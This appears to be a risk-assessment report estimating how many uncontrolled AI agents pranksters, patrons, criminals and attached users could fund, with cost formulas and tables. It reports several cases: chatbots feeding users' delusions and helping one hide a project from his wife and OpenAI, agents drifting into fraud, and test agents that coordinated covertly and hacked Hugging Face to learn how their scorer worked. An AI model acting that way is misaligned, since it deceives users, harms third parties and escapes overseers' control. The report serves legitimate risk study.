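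The post is weak evidence of how common any of this is. Lopez does not give an exact number of accounts, say how many failed to fit the pattern, or compare them with ordinary ChatGPT users. People who talk to a persona in private would not appear in the search. Lopez also had few full conversations, so it is often unclear whether the AI or the user first suggested a project.

Lopez compares the personas to parasites because many seem to spread by feeding their users' false beliefs. One commenter objected that the post hardly examines what the users believed. If they thought they were helping a sentient being in trouble, their behaviour would be misguided altruism and would need no special explanation. Lopez replied that altruism played a part, but so did the inflated sense of importance that the AI encouraged in users. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up, points out that the comparison had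 been mostly descriptive and considers what predictions follow from it.

The disagreement affects how easily an agent could recruit. If users help because they already believe that AI can suffer, an agent can win over only people who are open to that belief. If flattery is enough, many more people might be susceptible. Interviews with users could help settle this, but Lopez did not conduct any.

The projects also became less common after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025. Lopez saw people grieve for the model and then return to posting about their old interests. The removal gave devoted users an obvious reason to pay for an independent version. Some may have done so privately, but most had little need to because OpenAI quickly restored the model.

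### Companions and free agents

Someone who pays for a companion wants it to be there when they need it. A chatbot that only replies to messages can meet this need without tools, a wallet or the ability to act while the user is away, and it costs much less than an agent that works all day. The user who sets up GPT-4o through the API is paying for a service they direct, much like any other customer.

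Paying for an agent to act freely is different from paying for a companion. The agent would run up bills while its sponsor slept, and it might spend its time on things the sponsor never sees. It could even stop interacting with the sponsor altogether. Someone who loves a companion may therefore be unlikely to release it, unless they believe that it wants to be released and that its wishes matter more than their own.

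*They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* (Gold) describes James, a technology worker in upstate New York who became convinced in 2025 that ChatGPT was sentient. He spent nearly $1,000 on a computer for his basement to "free the digital God from its prison". ChatGPT advised him on what to buy, supplied commands for him to copy and praised the cover story he told his wife, that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. James told Michigan Public (2026) that he also tried to keep the project secret from OpenAI in case it shut the chatbot down.

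This is the clearest known case in which conversations with an AI led someone to spend money trying to free it, but the attempt failed. James admitted that the system he built was nothing like the conscious companion he had imagined. He had no copy of the model behind ChatGPT, so he could not have moved it to his basement, however much he spent. After about nine weeks, he read a newspaper article about a man with a similar delusion, recognised himself and sought help.

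The AI may not have started it, either. James now thinks one of his earlier conversations about sentience set off a kind of role-play that he mistook for the truth. An agent that deliberately looked for sponsors might find more people like him, or it might be less convincing to people who had not begun the conversation themselves.

No study measures how often attachment to a companion leads people to pay for an agent's independence. The nearest figure comes from Wu, who found that people asked for long-term preservation or independent use in 976 (1.7 per cent) of 57,419 classifiable posts. In many of those posts, they probably asked only for a companion that no company could take away.

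### Whether the money would keep coming

An agent that relies on persuasion needs repeat donors or a steady supply of new ones. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations in the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants back and gave them another £1 to divide. Neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had any detectable effect on how much participants gave this time.

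Changes of opinion lasted a little better. In the political experiments, AI had moved people's views by an average of 12.9 points out of 100 immediately after the conversation, and 1.9 points remained five to ten months later. An effect that small would be a weak basis for a monthly payment. But these people had stopped talking to the AI, whereas a persistent agent could write to its donors every day. The researchers have not tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

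People do keep paying for AI companions. From August 2025 to February 2026, GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT only with a paid subscription, and some people who kept subscribing were deeply attached to the model. But they got companionship in return, and OpenAI decided how the model ran.

AIs have persuaded people to make one-off gifts to a charity, and attachment has kept people paying for an AI companion. Conversation can also lead someone to spend a substantial sum on an AI's freedom, as James did with his computer. Nobody appears to have documented an agent that persuaded a stranger to pay its running costs and was still receiving the money months later.

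## How many agents the sponsors could keep running

Nobody has counted the people who would pay for a rogue AI agent, but we can still work out how their numbers, budgets and patience would limit the agents they could keep running. At $1 an hour per agent, an invented but plausible pool of sponsors could support about 170 uncontrolled agents at a time. At 2026 prices, the same pool could support between about 40 and 600, depending on the model. This limit fails if agents earn as much as they spend, or if each sponsor brings in at least one more. It also restricts the number of agents more tightly than the harm they could do.

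### From launches to running agents

The number of sponsors paying at any moment depends on how many start each month and how long they continue. If *L* people start paying each month and each pays for *T* months on average, the number of active sponsors, *S*, settles at:

$$S = L \times T$$

If 100 people start paying each month and each pays for three months, about 300 will be paying at any time. A hospital can estimate its number of patients in the same way, by multiplying daily admissions by the average stay in days.

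Suppose that each sponsor spends *b* dollars a month on agents, and that a share *u* of this goes to uncontrolled agents, meaning those that nobody effectively directs. A fraudster who reads his agents' logs and changes their instructions has a *u* of zero. Together the *S* sponsors spend *S* × *b* × *u* dollars a month on uncontrolled agents.

One agent running continuously for a month (an agent-month) costs *c*, so *N* agents cost *N* × *c*. If they earn back a share *r* of this, their recovery rate, the sponsors have to cover only the rest. Setting that gap equal to the sponsors' spending gives the number of agents they can support. Since pranksters and criminals have very different budgets, the calculation treats each class of sponsor separately and adds up the results:

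$$N = \sum_{\text{classes}} \frac{S \times b \times u}{c \times (1 - r)}$$

The formula leaves out agents that run on stolen computing.

### Three examples at $1 an hour

A month has about 730 hours, so an agent that costs $1 an hour costs about $730 a month. The hourly rate is a round figure for illustration. It comes to $24 a day, well below the $75 a day that Bollinger and colleagues estimate for a very active agent.

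Suppose 100 pranksters a month each pay for one agent for two weeks, about as long as ChaosGPT and MJ Rathbun were active in public. Two weeks is roughly half a month, so about 50 agents are running at any time. Each prankster spends about $340 in total.

A patron who gives $50,000, as Andreessen did to Truth Terminal, pays for about 68 agent-months, enough to run 68 agents for a month or one agent for more than five years. If the agents recover 80 per cent of their costs, the patron pays only $146 per agent-month, and the same gift covers about 342 agent-months.

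Criminals could have far more to spend. If they spent $100 million a year on agents, about half of one per cent of the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025, they could run about 11,400 at a time. But they have good reasons to keep control of their agents. If only 1 per cent of the money went to agents they don't control, it would pay for about 114 at a time. The 1 per cent is a guess, meant mostly to cover agents that criminals fail to control through incompetence or neglect.

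If one patron gives $50,000 each year and the agents earn nothing, the money supports about six agents on average. Adding the 50 from pranksters and the 114 from criminals brings the total to 170.

This total leaves out states because there is no evidence that any state pays for undirected agents. A single state programme spending $1 million a month on them would add about 1,370 agents, eight times the rest of the pool. The total also leaves out token speculators, whose money arrives too erratically to treat as a monthly budget.

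### What agents cost in 2026

The lowest well-documented figure comes from MiniMax, an AI company that released a model called M2.5 in February 2026. MiniMax says the model costs $1 an hour to run at 100 tokens a second and $0.30 an hour at half that speed, and that $10,000 would keep four copies running for a year. That is about $208 a month per agent.

The claim looks optimistic for a busy agent. MiniMax charges $0.30 per million tokens that the fast version reads and $2.40 per million that it writes. An hour of writing at 100 tokens a second costs about 86 cents, which leaves 14 cents of the dollar for reading, enough for less than half a million tokens. In MiniMax's own coding test, the model used an average of 3.52 million tokens per task in 22.8 minutes, or about 9.3 million an hour. At 100 tokens a second, it can have written at most 360,000 of these, so it must have read the rest.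 It reads so much because a typical agent sends the model much of its earlier work again at every step.

At the fast version's list prices, that would cost about $3.50 an hour. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, so the real cost would probably be between $1 and $3.50. If the slow version's price is too low by the same factor, an agent-month costs up to $740 instead of $208, which happens to be close to the illustrative $730.

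Several sources suggest that an agent using one of the best commercial models costs about $3,000 a month. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Peter Steinberger ran about 100 coding agents for 30 days for $1.3 million, or $13,000 per agent. Steinberger said the bill would have been about $300,000, or $3,000 per agent, without a faster and more expensive mode. His employer, OpenAI, paid the bill. The agents used 603 billion tokens, or about 8.4 million per agent per hour if they all ran continuously, which is close to the rate in MiniMax's test.

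Nicholas Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that he spent $20,000 on 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run. The project took two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). Each agent therefore cost about $2,700 a month if all 16 ran continuously, and more if they were sometimes idle. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, gives each model up to $300 and 72 hours to attempt an unsolved mathematical problem. A model that used all the money and time would cost about $3,040 a month, though the $300 is a spending cap, not a measured cost.

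All of these agents were running intensive tasks in code or mathematics. An agent that started up every four hours to post a joke would cost far less.

The number of agents a sponsor could afford to run depends heavily on the choice of model. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) used official price lists from November to compare the cost of reading a million tokens and writing 200,000. This would cost 20 cents with GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model compared, and $16 with Claude Fable 5.2, the most expensive. The 80-fold gap would be smaller if the more expensive model needed fewer attempts.

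Some sponsors also pay much less than their agents cost to run. The Next Web reports that OpenAI lets OpenClaw's users run agents through a $23-a-month subscription, while Anthropic blocked its own subscribers from doing so because the agents used too much computing. At OpenAI's price, $50,000 would buy about 2,170 months. Usage limits would probably keep each agent far below $3,000 worth of work, but the provider would cover the cost of any work beyond $23.

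Costs may well fall further. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, an economist at the payments company Ramp says competition is bringing down the price of frontier models, even as businesses use more tokens. Meta expects its agent, Muse, to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Big tech wants everyone to use an AI agent*. If running an agent cost sponsors a tenth as much, they could run ten times as many on the same budget.

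Harder work may not become cheaper as quickly. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. In data available by December 2025, this ranged from $0.40 to $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. Ord saw moderate evidence that the hourly cost was rising as agents took on longer tasks, though he suspected the figures for OpenAI's models were too high.

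Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the cost of agents relative to people had not risen across successive frontier models, and that among tasks the models completed, longer ones were no more expensive relative to human labour. If Ord is right, a sponsor's money goes much further on simple work such as spam than on a long and difficult project, but the gap is smaller if Redwood Research is right.

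### The examples at 2026 prices

The table repeats the examples with MiniMax's figure for a cheap agent and $3,000 for a frontier agent. It assumes that sponsors' budgets stay the same, so each prankster still spends at a rate of $730 a month.

| Example | Cheap agent, $208 a month | Illustration, $730 a month | Frontier agent, $3,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pranksters, 50 paying at a time | 175 agents | 50 agents | 12 agents |
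| Patron's $50,000, agents earn nothing | 240 agent-months | 68 agent-months | 17 agent-months |
| Patron's $50,000, agents recover 80% | 1,200 agent-months | 342 agent-months | 83 agent-months |
| Criminals' $100 million a year, all on uncontrolled agents | 40,000 agents | 11,400 agents | 2,800 agents |
| Criminals' $100 million a year, 1% on uncontrolled agents | 400 agents | 114 agents | 28 agents |

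The pool that supported 170 agents at $730 a month would support about 595 cheap agents or 41 frontier agents. In practice, a prankster who wanted a frontier agent might pay more or stop sooner. His $340 would keep one running for about three and a half days.

The third row is misleading in one respect, because the recovery rate depends on the agent's cost. An agent that costs $730 a month and recovers 80 per cent of that earns $584. A cheap agent with that income would have money left over and need no sponsor. A frontier agent with the same income would recover only 19 per cent of its costs, and $50,000 would buy about 21 agent-months instead of 83. A more expensive model is therefore worth running for profit only if the extra income covers the extra cost.

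### When agents pay for themselves

As the recovery rate rises, each dollar from a sponsor supports more agents, slowly at first and then very quickly.

| Recovery rate | Agents supported by money that would otherwise support one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

At 100 per cent, an agent meets the break-even condition and the formula would divide by zero. Sponsors then no longer limit the number of agents, although they may still pay for launches.

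Demand for the agents' work also limits how many can keep running. If customers will spend at most $100,000 a month on what a group of agents sells, that income can support about 137 agents at $730 each. Any more would have to share the same income, so the average recovery rate would fall below 100 per cent and the extra agents would need sponsors again. Hosts and model providers may also shut agents down before demand becomes the limit.

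The evidence on what agents earn is thin. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of whether agents can complete freelance projects to a professional standard. A leading agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, so a client would accept about one in 40 of its attempts. Newer models would probably do better.

One builder reported on LinkedIn that his agent had written over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At $1 an hour, running the agent for that week would have cost $168, leaving a small profit. At $3,000 a month, it would have cost about $690, and the earnings would have covered 29 per cent of that. The report covers only one week and nobody has verified it, but it shows how a cheap agent might break even on very modest work.

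An average recovery rate can also hide large differences, as average memecoin income does. If one agent in ten earns eight times its costs and the others earn nothing, the average is 80 per cent, but the other nine still need a sponsor to pay all their costs unless the successful agent shares its surplus.

### When sponsors bring in successors

The pool also grows if sponsors recruit each other, whether they do it themselves or their agents do it for them. Suppose that each sponsor brings in *k* new sponsors on average before stopping. Then 100 people who start by themselves bring in 100*k*, who bring in 100*k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, this series has a limit and the number of active sponsors becomes:

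$$S = \frac{L \times T}{1 - k}$$

In the prankster example, 50 pranksters are paying at any time when *k* is 0, 100 when *k* is 0.5, and 500 when *k* is 0.9.

If *k* is exactly 1, each sponsor finds a replacement before leaving, so the 100 new pranksters who start each month without being recruited increase the pool by 100 a month. If *k* is above 1, growth speeds up. With a *k* of 1.2 and two weeks of support from each sponsor, every generation of sponsors is a fifth larger than the last. Twelve generations later, after about six months, a generation would be about nine times as large.

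Such growth would stop when sponsors ran out of people willing to join. If later recruits gave less, as people who join a cause through a friend may do, the number of agents supported would grow more slowly than the number of sponsors.

Nothing suggests that *k* is close to 1 now, since nobody appears to have documented an agent winning even one lasting sponsor. A popular persona could briefly be an exception, but the GPT-4o users who spread their personas mostly had no agent to help pay for.

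### How a sponsor's motive limits harm

Fifty agents that post jokes count the same in the formula as fifty that commit fraud, but the harm agents do depends greatly on what their sponsor wants. A prankster may be content with an alarming tweet, and a patron may only want a favourite character to keep talking. A criminal who neglects an agent, however, has usually already given it an illegal goal and the tools to pursue it.

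A sponsor's wishes are only a rough guide, because an agent nobody directs can do things its sponsor never wanted. MJ Rathbun, for example, was supposed to improve scientific software. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent told to keep earning money may drift into spam, phishing or other illegal work because it pays better, even if its builder never intended this. A sponsor who wants an agent to support itself may therefore increase both the number of agents and the harm each one does. Training a model to be unwilling to break the law would reduce this risk, but Qu and colleagues do not expect such training to eliminate it.

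Harm also depends on when a sponsor would stop. Suppose two patrons can each afford to host an agent for a year, but one would shut it down a week after it first hurt somebody, while the other believes the agent has a right to run and would ignore complaints. If both agents turn harmful in the first month, the first patron's agent does damage for a week and the second's does damage for most of a year. The formula counts the two patrons equally until the first patron's agent does harm.

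If a patron's only control over an agent is paying for it, stopping the payments may not end the harm for some time. An agent that costs $1 an hour to run and has saved $5,000 can keep running for almost seven months without them.

The third limit is which models a sponsor can get. Most private sponsors have to use a commercial model or one they can run themselves. MiniMax lists M2.5 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The company claims that M2.5 matches the speed of Claude Opus 4.6 on a standard coding test at a tenth of the cost, which suggests that a cheap model can still be capable. A hobbyist still cannot buy the unreleased models that AI developers test internally, which may be considerably more capable.

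### Whether a few agents could matter

Qu and colleagues argue that even a small number of agents may have a large effect if they are hard to shut down, pay for themselves and can copy themselves. They cite early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains as precedents, all of which seemed marginal at first.

These precedents fit self-funding agents better than sponsored ones. Malware and botnets spread at their victims' expense, and people could earn coins by running blockchain software. None of them needed a sponsor to pay for each new copy. A sponsored agent cannot spread from a small start in the same way unless it finds more sponsors, begins to earn money or steals computing power.

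The objection is much stronger for harm that takes only one agent, such as publishing somebody's private records or breaking into a hospital's computer systems. If each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious incident in any month, the pool of 170 has an 18 per cent chance of causing at least one in a year. Cutting the pool to 17 reduces that chance to 2 per cent, but it returns to 18 per cent if each remaining agent is ten times as likely to cause one.

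A limit on the number of agents is therefore worth having, but better models could cancel its effect. It protects more against harm that grows with each added agent, such as spam, or that requires many agents to work together.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an improvised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test.

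OpenAI paid for the test that led to the attack, but it describes the test as routine and the agents' actions as an unintended result of their attempts to complete it. METR concludes that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI could stop the agents, but for days it did not know what they were doing. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began to contain the agents the next day.

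For about two days, this one accident involved four times as many uncontrolled agents as the illustrative sponsor pool could keep running. An estimate of sponsored rogue agents therefore leaves out those that run without a sponsor. The largest groups could come from companies that already run thousands of agents for their own purposes.

The incident also shows why a monthly average can mislead. If all 700 agents ran for the full two days, they used about 46 agent-months, slightly fewer than the 50 that pranksters' agents use in a month. This would cost about $138,000 at $3,000 per agent-month, or about $34,000 at $1 an hour. These figures are rough, because some of the agents stopped sooner and OpenAI does not pay its own list prices. A patron with $50,000 could pay for a burst of this size at $1 an hour per agent, but the same money would run only six agents for a year.

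Such a patron would probably not get the same result. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. Cheap agents might be much worse at finding weaknesses or at working together.

The number of agents mattered in this case. METR found that the agents reached some milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even if it had run for a long time. In some experiments, one agent risked failing its own task to gather information for the others. Activity against Hugging Face dropped after a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, stopped at the same time around the start of 12 July. METR does not know why they stopped, and it thinks a lack of useful results also contributed to the drop.

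OpenAI had strong reasons not to let this happen again. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reported that the incident was costing the company millions while it prepared to go public, although its existing research budget may have covered some of the computing. An anonymous hobbyist whose agents did the same would have less to lose.

### Which inputs matter most

The estimate of 170 agents depends much more on some guesses than on others. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest fixed, assuming each agent costs $730 a month and earns nothing. The ranges are judgements, and wider ones would change how the inputs rank.

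| Input | Range tried | Agents supported | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of criminals' spending that goes to uncontrolled agents | 0 to 10% | 56 to 1,197 | 21 |
| Cost of an agent-month | $3,000 to $208 | 41 to 595 | 14 |
| Average time that a prankster pays | 3 days to 6 months | 130 to 720 | 6 |
| Recovery rate | 0 to 80% | 170 to 850 | 5 |
| Pranksters who start each month | 10 to 1,000 | 125 to 620 | 5 |
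| New sponsors that each prankster brings in | 0 to 0.9 | 170 to 620 | 4 |
| Patrons' gifts per year | $5,000 to $500,000 | 165 to 221 | 1.3 |

The share of criminals' spending that goes to neglected agents comes first because criminals have by far the largest budget and nobody has measured that share. If it were 10 per cent, criminals would have far more neglected agents than everyone else. Investigators could narrow the range of estimates by recording how often they find an agent that nobody seems to be directing.

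The cost of running an agent is easier to check, since providers publish their prices and some users publish their bills. The main remaining uncertainties are which model sponsors would choose and how much work the agent would do.

The number of pranksters could be well outside the range in the table. Within weeks of its opening, Moltbook had agents belonging to about 17,000 human accounts. If 1 per cent of those owners left an agent running without direction each month, they alone would account for 170 launches a month. But most of the accounts that Li first classed as autonomous soon went quiet, so such people may keep paying for closer to three days than six months.

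Gifts from patrons make little difference to the total, even at $500,000 a year. They could still determine whether a particular agent survives, and a famous agent might receive far more than $500,000 a year.

The recovery rate ranks only fourth in the table because its range ends at 80 per cent. At 95 per cent, the same sponsors could support about 3,400 agents, and at 100 per cent their budgets would no longer set a limit. Doubling the number of pranksters from 100 to 200 a month adds 50 agents when the recovery rate is zero, while raising the recovery rate from 90 to 95 per cent would add about 1,700. Once agents nearly cover their own costs, a small increase in their earnings could therefore matter more than a large increase in the number of sponsors.
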